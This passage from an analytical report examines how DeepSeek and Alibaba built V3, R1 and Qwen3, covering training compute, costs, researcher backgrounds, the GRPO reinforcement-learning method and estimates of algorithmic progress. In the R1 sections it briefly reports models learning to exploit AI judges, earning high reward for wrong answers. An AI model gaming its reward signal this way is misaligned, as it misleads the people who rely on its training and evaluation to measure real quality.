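| 8-bit training | Several methods, up to 2024 | Nothing | Finer scaling, the precision workaround and use at this scale |
| Overlapping communication | Chimera, 2021, and Zero Bubble, 2023 | Nothing | DualPipe and custom communication code |

Every component of V3 has a public history. Most of the basic ideas came from other people's papers, and DeepSeek's main contribution was to refine and combine them and make them work on its chips. DeepSeek had also tried several components in public before V3, including the new expert design 11 months earlier and MLA seven months earlier.

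As Aschenbrenner noted, the leading American laboratories had largely stopped publishing their methods by 2024. But Google's papers on mixture of experts were still available, and Meta and others were still publishing. This research gave a capable team enough to build on for a model like V3.

### Training compute and cost

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 3.4 × 10²⁴. The same calculation gives about 1.0 × 10²⁴ for V2, which had 21 billion active parameters and trained on 8.1 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used more than three times as much compute to train V3 as V2, so some of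 V3's improvement came from more compute rather than better methods.

DeepSeek reports that the main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 54 days. That works out to about 340 trillion useful operations per second per chip, roughly a third of the chip's rated speed for 16-bit numbers and a sixth for 8-bit numbers. Those rates are believable, so DeepSeek could have finished the run in the reported hours without a hidden supply of chips.

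Willison points out in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours to train on a similar amount of text, 11 times as many as V3. Llama is a dense model, which means it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, so it also needed about 11 times as many operations. Meta and DeepSeek therefore got almost the same number of operations out of each chip-hour. V3 took fewer chip-hours because it uses fewer parameters per token, an idea that had been public since 2017. The 8-bit training and DualPipe let a mixture of experts on poorly connected chips run about as efficiently as Meta's dense model.

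The well-known cost figure of $5.576 million assumes a rent of $2 an hour for the 2.788 million chip-hours used across all stages of training. The main run cost $5.328 million, teaching the model to handle longer texts cost $238,000, and the final stage, in which DeepSeek trained it to be a useful assistant, cost $10,000.

DeepSeek stated plainly that the $5.6 million total leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of gathering data, and it assumes a rental price for chips that may bear little relation to what the company actually spent on them. Much of the press and public nevertheless treated the total as the cost of developing V3.

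In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert of the research institute Ai2 estimated that preparatory experiments probably took two to four times as much compute as DeepSeek had reported for the model. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would add $11 million to $22 million. He put the cost of running the whole company for a year at around $500 million.

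Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost another $944 million. According to heise's *DeepSeek*, SemiAnalysis based the server figure on about 60,000 chips of four types. V3 was trained on a cluster with 3.4% as many chips. DeepSeek shares the 60,000 chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, which uses some of them for trading. The estimate is therefore a rough value for two companies' equipment and overstates the cost of developing V3.

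These figures measure different things, and none refutes DeepSeek's figure for the final run. But the company benefited from public confusion, and Lambert notes that a Chinese company short of chips has an obvious reason to advertise how much it can do with little.

The larger spending estimates make it more plausible that DeepSeek developed its methods independently. A company that had spent only $5.6 million in total could hardly have afforded to discover anything, so its success would have suggested that it was using someone else's methods. The technical report describes some of DeepSeek's trial runs. By the six-operations rule, the eight main ones for load balancing and two-token prediction took about 11% as much compute as training V3 itself, and DeepSeek must have run many others that it did not describe.

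### DeepSeek's researchers

Know-how can also cross borders when people change jobs. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the researchers named on five DeepSeek papers in OpenAlex, a public database of research publications. Of the 201 researchers whose affiliations they found, 111 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had had an American affiliation, but for 31 of them it lasted just one year.

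The researchers with American experience were among the most accomplished, averaging about twice as many citations as the whole group. American universities probably contributed something. But the study's list of 65 American institutions includes Google only once and does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The researchers' publication records therefore show almost no staff moving from the leading American laboratories to DeepSeek.

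OpenAlex reconstructs careers from publications, so it would miss a job that produced no papers. It can also mix up people with the same name, which may be why the list includes Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and an organisation for infants and toddlers. Such mix-ups would tend to exaggerate foreign experience, so the share of researchers with purely Chinese careers may be higher than the study found.

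In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, the same researchers extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors, and the result hardly changed. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

### What the technical report leaves open

Since the weights are public, anyone can check that V3 has the structure DeepSeek describes. Other researchers have reused its methods. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026), for example, combines DeepSeek's expert design with V3's router and bias method. Both are good evidence that the methods are real, but they can't show how DeepSeek first obtained them. A company could get a tip from a rival's employee and then cite a public paper on the same subject.

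In its technical report, DeepSeek lists the settings it used, such as how fast the model learned at each stage, but says little about how it chose them. Some of the most useful secrets, such as a list of settings that work or of ideas a rival had already tried and abandoned, could save months of experiments and would leave no trace in such a report. There is no sign that DeepSeek had this kind of help, but the report isn't enough to rule it out.

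DeepSeek discloses much less about its training data. It writes that it used more mathematics and programming than for V2, covered more languages and removed more duplicated material, but Willison notes that the 14.8 trillion tokens are "not otherwise documented". DeepSeek names better data as one reason V3 improved on V2, so outsiders cannot check part of the explanation for its success. They also cannot tell from the report how much of the text came from other companies' models. Leading American companies are similarly secretive about their data.

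DeepSeek disclosed one source of machine-written data, an internal version of its own reasoning model, R1. It used R1 to produce worked answers in mathematics, programming and logic, and trained V3 on them in the final stage. When DeepSeek trained an older model, V2.5, on similar data, that model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%. R1 therefore contributed to V3's strong results in mathematics, and whether DeepSeek achieved them independently depends partly on how it built R1.

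## How Chinese developers reproduced reasoning models

R1 is a reasoning model, a type the public first saw when OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. OpenAI withheld the training method and the raw chains of thought. DeepSeek could build V3 largely from published papers, but no paper described how to train o1. That makes o1 a strong test of whether secrecy can protect a lead.

### What OpenAI gave away

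OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, says that OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. Accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. The post does not describe the algorithm, the training problems or how OpenAI rewarded good answers.

OpenAI published a few of o1-preview's chains of thought as examples, but otherwise showed users only machine-written summaries. It listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the rest.

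The scores gave rivals a clear target. On AIME 2024, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems with one attempt at each. o1-preview solved 44.6%, and the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74.4%.

Some outsiders recognised the techniques at once. In *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (2024), a forum thread that Floris van Doorn opened on the day of the launch, Jason Rute wrote that the approach was very like existing methods for proving theorems by computer, which also combine search with reinforcement learning. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as an extension of asking a model to think step by step, a trick researchers had published in May 2022. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), an October talk on OpenAI's forum, three contributors to o1 discussed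 how the model breaks problems into steps and corrects its errors. A competent laboratory could learn from these sources where to look, though not the full method.

### From o1-preview to Qwen3

| Date | Model | Developer | Months after o1-preview | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 2.3 | Access through its chat site, with visible reasoning |
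| 27 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 2.5 | Weights, but no research paper |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 4.3 | Weights and a detailed paper |
| January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | About 4 | A technical report |
| 5 March 2025 | QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 5.7 | Weights |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba | About 7 | Weights, then a technical report in May |

DeepSeek (2024) claimed at launch that R1-Lite-Preview matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests. *Reasoning Revealed* gives the AIME scores as 52.5% for DeepSeek's model and 44.6% for OpenAI's, but adds that DeepSeek's model did worse on graduate-level science, practical coding and logic puzzles. DeepSeek also showed that scores rose as the model spent longer reasoning, as OpenAI had done for o1. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek let users read the model's reasoning as it appeared.

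Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview came out a week later. Willison's *QwQ* (2024) called it "clearly inspired by" o1. The model scored 50.0% on AIME, according to the *QwQ-32B-Preview* page of DeepInfra, a company that hosts it. Alibaba did not publish a research paper with the model, as ETCentric's *Qwen with Questions* (2024) noted, so outsiders could test it but not see how Alibaba had trained it.

These were previews of small or unfinished models, and they matched OpenAI's preview rather than the full o1, which OpenAI released in December. R1 caught up with the full o1 about a month later. A third company, Moonshot, had settled on the same general method. Its report on Kimi k1.5, subtitled *Scaling Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, came out in the same month as R1.

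### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, from V3's base model using only reinforcement learning, with no worked solutions to imitate. DeepSeek instructed the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, and a program scored the result.

The program could do this because the questions had checkable answers. For mathematics it compared the final answer with the correct one, and for programming it ran the code on test cases. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a separate reward for following the required format. DeepSeek avoided using another AI model to judge the reasoning, because in long training runs a model tends to find answers that the judge scores highly but that are wrong.

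DeepSeek turned the rewards into training signals with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, 16 in this case, and GRPO compares them with one another. If answer *i* has reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also limits how much each update can change the model and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

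Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. If three of the four are right, each right answer gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so each answer with the rarer outcome always has the stronger effect. If all four are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

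The method therefore needs a base model that is already right some of the time. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, made this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*. A model with a 15.6% chance of solving a problem, which was R1-Zero's average on AIME before training, has a 93% chance of producing at least one right answer in 16 attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving it has only a 15% chance of doing so. The training may therefore do almost nothing for a weak base model, even if it works well on a strong one.

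R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek let the model answer each problem 16 times and took the most common answer. The chains of thought grew much longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek takes this as a sign that the model had learned to check its work. Kambhampati is sceptical, because the rewards reinforce everything in a successful answer, including the dead ends. This disagreement doesn't affect the gap with OpenAI, which depends on the scores, and DeepSeek raised those without using any examples of o1's reasoning.

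DeepSeek's researchers published GRPO in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so it was not a response to that model. A laboratory without GRPO could probably have trained a similar model using the standard alternative, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This would have taken more memory and computation, because PPO also trains a second model of about the same size to predict rewards. When DeepSeek compared the two methods on a model with 16 billion parameters, PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning.

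### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, and it was weak at writing and general conversation. To fix this, DeepSeek started again from V3's base model and trained R1 in four stages.

1. DeepSeek collected thousands of correct R1-Zero solutions. People rewrote some of them in a more natural style, V3 rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on them.
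2. It applied reinforcement learning with checkable answers, as for R1-Zero, and added a small reward for keeping to one language.
3. It used the resulting model to write many solutions, kept the correct ones, and combined about 600,000 of these reasoning examples with about 200,000 on other subjects, such as writing and translation. It fine-tuned the base model on the full set of 804,745.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning covered general requests as well as reasoning. Here DeepSeek did use AI models as judges of helpfulness and harmlessness, but helpfulness scores entered only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use encouraged the model to exploit the judge.

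The first stage lowered the AIME score from R1-Zero's 77.9% to 59.0%. The later stages raised it to 79.8%, only about two points above R1-Zero, so reinforcement learning with checkable answers had already produced nearly all the mathematical ability. The whole process improved other skills far more, which made the model useful. R1 scored 83.3% for following precise instructions, against 46.6% for R1-Zero, and its rating in programming contests rose from 1,444 to 2,029.

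R1 was close to the December version of o1 on most tests that DeepSeek reported for both. It scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 against o1's 79.2%, a difference of about a tenth of a question on a 15-question paper. It was slightly ahead on one coding test, 65.9% to 63.4%, and behind on graduate-level science, 71.5% to 75.7%. The widest gap was on short factual questions, where R1 scored 30.1% and o1 47.0%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

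Test questions can leak into training data, and DeepSeek acknowledges that its filters would miss paraphrased ones. AIME 2025 is a better comparison because it took place after R1's release. R1 averaged 11.3 out of 15 and o1 averaged 12.0, which put R1 slightly behind after a very small lead on the 2024 exam.

### What the training cost

DeepSeek's original paper of January 2025 gave no figures for cost or hardware, according to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*. The company added them to the version that Nature published that September. Training took 101,000 chip-hours on H800s for R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1, and creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000. At $2 an hour, the total of 147,000 chip-hours would cost $294,000.

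Like the $5.6 million for V3, this figure leaves out salaries and the preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older chips. It also leaves out the cost of V3 itself, the base model that DeepSeek trained further. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* therefore adds the $294,000 to the roughly $6 million for the base model.

Turning V3 into R1 took DeepSeek about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3, which suggests how a lead in reasoning models could erode. The main runs for R1-Zero and R1 lasted about 198 and 80 hours on 512 chips, less than 12 days in all. The training questions were not especially hard to obtain either. DeepSeek used roughly 80,000 for this part of the training, mostly competition problems, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles.

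A company that already had a strong base model therefore needed little extra compute to catch up with o1. It mainly needed to know how to use that compute, which OpenAI had tried to keep secret.

### What Qwen3 adds

Alibaba's Qwen3 models show that this result did not depend on DeepSeek's particular base model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes eight models. The largest has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses the small experts DeepSeek introduced but has no shared expert. It also uses a more conventional form of attention than V3 does, and it balances its experts with a penalty applied across large batches. DeepSeek had found that this kind of alternative to its own balancing method also worked.

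Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3 used. The largest took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by the six-operations rule, roughly 1.4 times as much as V3. It beat V3 on 14 of 15 benchmarks in Alibaba's own tests of the base models.

Training on this text had three stages. The first used more than 30 trillion tokens and covered general knowledge and 119 languages. The second used about five trillion tokens with a higher proportion of science, programming and reasoning, and the third taught the models to handle longer texts. Trillions of the tokens came from earlier Qwen models, which wrote textbooks, questions and answers, and code. Another Qwen model extracted text from many PDF documents. Aschenbrenner had named synthetic data as one of the American labs' ways past the data wall, and by early 2025 Alibaba was producing it on a very large scale.

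Alibaba then used four stages to train its largest models to reason. It fine-tuned them on long chains of thought, applied reinforcement learning to mathematics and programming, trained them to answer with or without a chain of thought, and finished with reinforcement learning on general tasks. The sequence is close to R1's. The largest model scored 85.7% on AIME 2024 and 81.5% on AIME 2025, somewhat above both R1 and the December version of o1.

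The smaller models learned mostly by distillation from Alibaba's own larger ones. In distillation, a small model can imitate answers that the large model has already written, or write its own answers and learn from the large model's response to them. Alibaba found that distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning for these models and took less computation. In January, DeepSeek had similarly fine-tuned four Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on R1's 800,000 examples.

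Once a developer has one strong reasoning model, it can produce smaller ones cheaply, which is also why outsiders might want to distil someone else's model. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that R1's licence lets anyone use its outputs to train new models, so outsiders could distil it without breaking any rules.

Qwen3 is weaker evidence of independent discovery than its results might suggest, because Alibaba's report cites R1, whose recipe had been public for three months when Qwen3 came out. The November preview of QwQ is better evidence because it preceded DeepSeek's paper by two months, but Alibaba didn't document how it trained that model. The next version, QwQ-32B, came out six weeks after R1. Willison (2025), in *QwQ-32B*, quotes Alibaba's claim that this model performed about as well as R1 with only 32 billion parameters, which the company attributed to reinforcement learning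 on a strong base model.

### Reproductions outside China's leading laboratories

After January 2025, other groups could test DeepSeek's recipe, and many did. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature that R1 might have inspired almost all work that year on reinforcement learning in language models.

Several groups published their methods. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) cites Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open-source project that applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, as DeepSeek had done for R1-Zero. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) cites three more, including SimpleRL-Zoo, which tried the approach on a range of open base models.

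*RLVE* (2025) cites DeepScaleR, whose developers at the University of California, Berkeley, claimed to have surpassed o1-preview with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. They started from a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so their result shows how far others could extend R1 but not whether they could have built it on their own.

These projects helped test whether DeepSeek's published method worked without anything the company might have left out. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, and media reports in January said that researchers at OpenAI suspected it of training R1 on their models' outputs, which DeepSeek denied. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who also reviewed the Nature paper, said he could not be completely sure that R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's outputs. But he thought the replication attempts showed that the method was probably good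 enough without those outputs.

Replication is good evidence that DeepSeek's recipe works, but it can't show how DeepSeek found it. A group following published instructions doesn't have to choose among a dozen plausible methods, and a company that had received a useful hint could have published the same instructions.

### Why several teams succeeded so quickly

Three Chinese companies had reasoning models within about four months of o1-preview. The teams had read the same papers and seen the same product, and by late November they could read the reasoning of DeepSeek's preview model on screen, so the three models should not be counted as independent discoveries.

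Several teams might well have developed reasoning models in 2025 without OpenAI's example. Step-by-step prompting was already two years old, and DeepSeek had developed GRPO and begun rewarding correct answers in mathematics before OpenAI announced a reasoning model. Base models were also getting good enough for this training to work, which would have helped every leading laboratory at about the same time. DeepSeek's own base model for R1, V3, was trained on data running to July 2024, so it can't have been finished much before o1-preview appeared.

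But the dates suggest that OpenAI's example helped. None of the three companies had released a comparable model before OpenAI did in September 2024, and two of them released one within the next 11 weeks. OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked at scale and kept improving with more compute. A laboratory that had been dividing its chips among several uncertain projects could now put them into this one. The companies may also have had nearly finished models and rushed them out to compete with OpenAI, in which case OpenAI's release sped up their announcements more than their research.

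If the Chinese reasoning models came from an OpenAI leak, it would have had to reach three competing companies, directly or through one of them, and nobody has publicly shown that it did. Copying o1's reasoning from the product would also have been difficult because users could not see its raw chains of thought, though they could collect its answers and summaries. A base model can also absorb the outputs of older OpenAI models from the web, but R1-Zero's reinforcement learning needed only questions with known answers.

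Most likely, the teams were already close, and OpenAI's announcement showed them which approach to pursue. If so, protecting o1's algorithm better would have gained OpenAI little, because the most useful information was that the product existed and roughly how it worked. OpenAI could have concealed that only by not selling o1. This fits the RAND team's view of the reasoning model as an easily observed insight.

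This counts against Aschenbrenner's forecast that reinforcement learning would help American laboratories pull too far ahead to be caught. But the four months began with the release of o1-preview, and OpenAI must have found the method some time earlier. Secrecy may have been considerably more effective before the release, when rivals had no product to imitate.

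## How fast a given level of capability becomes cheaper

R1 cost little because DeepSeek already had V3, which it had trained with about a sixth of the compute used for GPT-4, an older and weaker model. That saving needs no special explanation if the compute required to reach a given level of capability was falling quickly enough for every developer.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If developers need 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some test score one year and 3 × 10²⁴ the next, progress is threefold a year. The term is a little misleading because it also covers gains from better training data, but it excludes cheaper chips, which lower the price of each operation rather than the number needed.

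The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The 95% range is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Aschenbrenner's figure of about threefold a year is in line with this. But the estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and it ends before reasoning models appeared.

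Members of the same group later used the method behind the ECI to produce a newer estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study that Google DeepMind paid for, assume that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. The estimates of *k* come from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, assuming that Meta used the same methods and data throughout a generation. They averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

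The result is very sensitive to *k*. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall, while using Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold fall. The full set of estimates ranges from no progress to a fiftyfold fall.

### The faster estimates for catching up

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, asked how fast the compute needed to reach a level of capability falls once somebody has reached it. This is closer to the question about Chinese developers. He calls this fall catch-up progress and distinguishes it from progress at the frontier, where nobody has yet shown that the next level is possible. A follower knows that the level can be reached, may have read how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs.

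MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of score thresholds on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through their compute over time. The median threshold gave a factor of 16 a year, and his weighted average was 57.

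Some of the lines are fitted to very few models. At a score of 45, the fitted rate is almost 30,000 times a year, largely because xAI's Grok 3 used a great deal of compute and an Anthropic model matched its score about a week later with far less. At a score of 50, the rate is only about two. Commenters objected that wasteful models such as Grok 3 were inflating the result. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and his main critic withdrew that objection.

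The same critic thought the figures too high, because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests and because reasoning models reduce training compute by using more compute each time they answer. But he expected the compute needed for one particular score to fall about 13-fold over the following year, so the disagreement was smaller than it first seemed. Scher's own overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

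Two of Alibaba's models illustrate what these rates include. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, a reduction of roughly 40 times per year. That figure excludes the compute used to train the larger Qwen3 models from which Alibaba distilled the small ones. A developer without a strong model to learn from could not have made the same reduction. The new model also writes much longer answers, which makes it more expensive to use than the old one.

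### Data, scale and the missing algorithms

Even a rate of ten times a year is hard to reconcile with how little the models themselves have changed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so ten times a year would make V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. V3's mixture of experts and more efficient attention can't account for a gain that large.

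Better data is probably part of the reason a given level of capability becomes cheaper. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues that it is most of the reason, though he thinks new methods, such as DeepSeek's MLA, have recently begun to matter more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) ran small experiments comparing model designs and public text collections from 2019 with ones from around 2025, and found that the data made the larger difference. They say it would be naive to conclude from this that the work on models hardly mattered.

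If progress comes mainly from data, a rival can achieve much of it by buying data, producing it, or using public collections of filtered text. But the source of that progress is also harder to check, because developers disclose little about their data.

Another part of the explanation is that some methods save a larger share of compute the more compute a developer uses. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements from small language models. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and together the post-2017 improvements they tested saved less than 90%.

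The exception was the transformer. In the paper's experiments, it needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, to reach an easy target and a 29th as much to reach a harder one. The paper extrapolates that, at the amounts of training compute typical of notable models in 2023, the change from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, which DeepMind published in 2022, reduced it by another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the progress the paper reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale. In very small models, the total reduction since 2012 was only about twentyfold.

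Gundlach and colleagues conclude that companies with a lot of compute have gained more from algorithmic progress than companies with little. This probably didn't handicap DeepSeek much, since it trained V3 with about 260 times the 2023 budget used in that calculation. The two large savings had also been public for years by the time DeepSeek needed them.

The measured rate also depends on the baseline model. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers seems to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold. These results come from very small models, though, and Epoch AI notes that some of the conclusions involve extrapolating over five orders of magnitude of compute.

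| Source | Period | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 times | Not given as a yearly rate |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Up to 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, catch-up only | 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 for his overall guess |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Recent years, including post-training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

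Some of the agreement among the lower figures is accidental. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of between three and four times a year. One is for pre-training compute, another is for the price of using a model, and the third is a guess by the head of Anthropic. Any one of them could be right or wrong regardless of the others.

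### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3

OpenAI has not said how much compute it used for GPT-4, but the usual outside estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek used about 3.4 × 10²⁴ for V3, which came out 21 months later. The compute needed therefore fell about 6.2-fold over that period, or about 2.8-fold a year (6.2^(12/21) ≈ 2.8). If the GPT-4 estimate is off by a factor of two in either direction, the yearly rate could be as low as 1.9 or as high as 4.2.

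This is a lower bound, because V3 is the better model. In an earlier edition of the ECI, V3's first version scored about six and a half points above GPT-4. With the average *k* from Ho and colleagues (2025), ten times more compute adds about nine ECI points, so reaching V3's level with GPT-4's methods would have taken about five times more compute than GPT-4 used. That is about thirty times what V3 used, which implies that the compute needed fell about sevenfold a year. This rough estimate is close to the sixfold annual rate for the field as a whole.

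DeepSeek-V2 is a more direct comparison because it matched GPT-4 on the ECI without surpassing it. It came out less than 14 months after GPT-4 and needed about a twentieth of the compute, so the compute required fell by a factor of roughly 14 per year. That rate is higher than most estimates of progress at the frontier but slightly lower than Scher's median for catching up.

Comparing one pair of models can't establish how fast costs fall, and a developer whose model happens to do well on the tests will seem more efficient than it is. But DeepSeek's savings are within the range that researchers have measured across many developers, so they can be explained without a secret source of methods, although the wider trend may also include some copying.

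### Amodei's cost curve

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that the cost of DeepSeek's V3 was in line with the usual trend. He guessed that better methods and hardware made a given level of capability about four times cheaper each year. A model as good as GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet should therefore have cost three to four times less to train by the time DeepSeek built V3. He also thought V3 was worse than those models, by enough to halve the cost again. On these estimates, normal progress would have made V3 about eight times cheaper than the American models of a year before.

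He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, for example, V3's reported $5.6 million was about a fifth of the cost, a smaller saving than his trend predicts. He concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best", and that it was unusual for a Chinese company to be the first to show the expected saving.

Amodei had an interest in concluding that V3 was an ordinary step along a known curve, because that would mean American companies had not fallen behind and export controls had not failed. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and he wrote that his main goal was to defend the controls. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's costs, and the fourfold rate and V3's shortfall were his own guesses. But the comparison with GPT-4 uses none of his figures and also makes V3 look fairly normal.

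His account doesn't depend on theft either. He called DeepSeek's engineers very talented, credited them with real innovations, and, for the sake of argument, accepted the company's description of its training. He took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled American models.

His prediction about reasoning models was more doubtful. He thought several companies could temporarily build good ones because everyone was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that this would quickly end as spending rose. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he also expected several companies to produce models of DeepSeek's quality very cheaply. The ECI lag grew in the second half of 2025 but did not keep growing in 2026, and higher spending had not put reasoning models out of Chinese companies' reach.

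### Why cheaper training does not close the gap

A lead can persist even if the cost of matching it falls several-fold each year. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of capability. In one of their examples, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer can build a better model for the same money, so by the time a follower can afford the leader's old model, the leader has used the same savings to build a better one.

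A simple calculation shows how large the resulting lag might be. Suppose the leader always has *r* times as much training compute as the follower and both use the same methods. Algorithmic progress makes each unit of compute *g* times as productive every year, and each developer's compute grows *h*-fold a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level once this growth has made up for the factor of *r*, so

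lag in years = ln *r* / ln(*g* × *h*).

If one side has ten times the other's compute and both sides' compute grows fourfold a year, roughly the rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, the lag depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. It is 11 months if algorithmic progress is threefold a year, about nine months if it is sixfold, and seven and a half if it is tenfold. The lag is constant from year to year because *r* is constant. Faster progress shortens the lag in months, but the leader remains ahead by the same amount of effective compute, worth about nine ECI points.

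These figures are close to Epoch's measured average lag of seven months. A follower with much less compute could therefore stay less than a year behind indefinitely without theft. The formula assumes that new methods reach both sides at once, which secrecy is meant to prevent. If the leader alone had a method that halved the compute it needed, *r* would double. At sixfold progress, that would add about two and a half months to the lag until the follower had an equally good method.

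Pilz and colleagues write that the lag grows if the leader increases its spending faster than the follower or keeps its best methods to itself. They thought both were happening in 2023. The lag shrinks if performance approaches a ceiling, as happened with software that reads handwritten digits, because the leader's savings then barely improve its performance while the follower continues to catch up.

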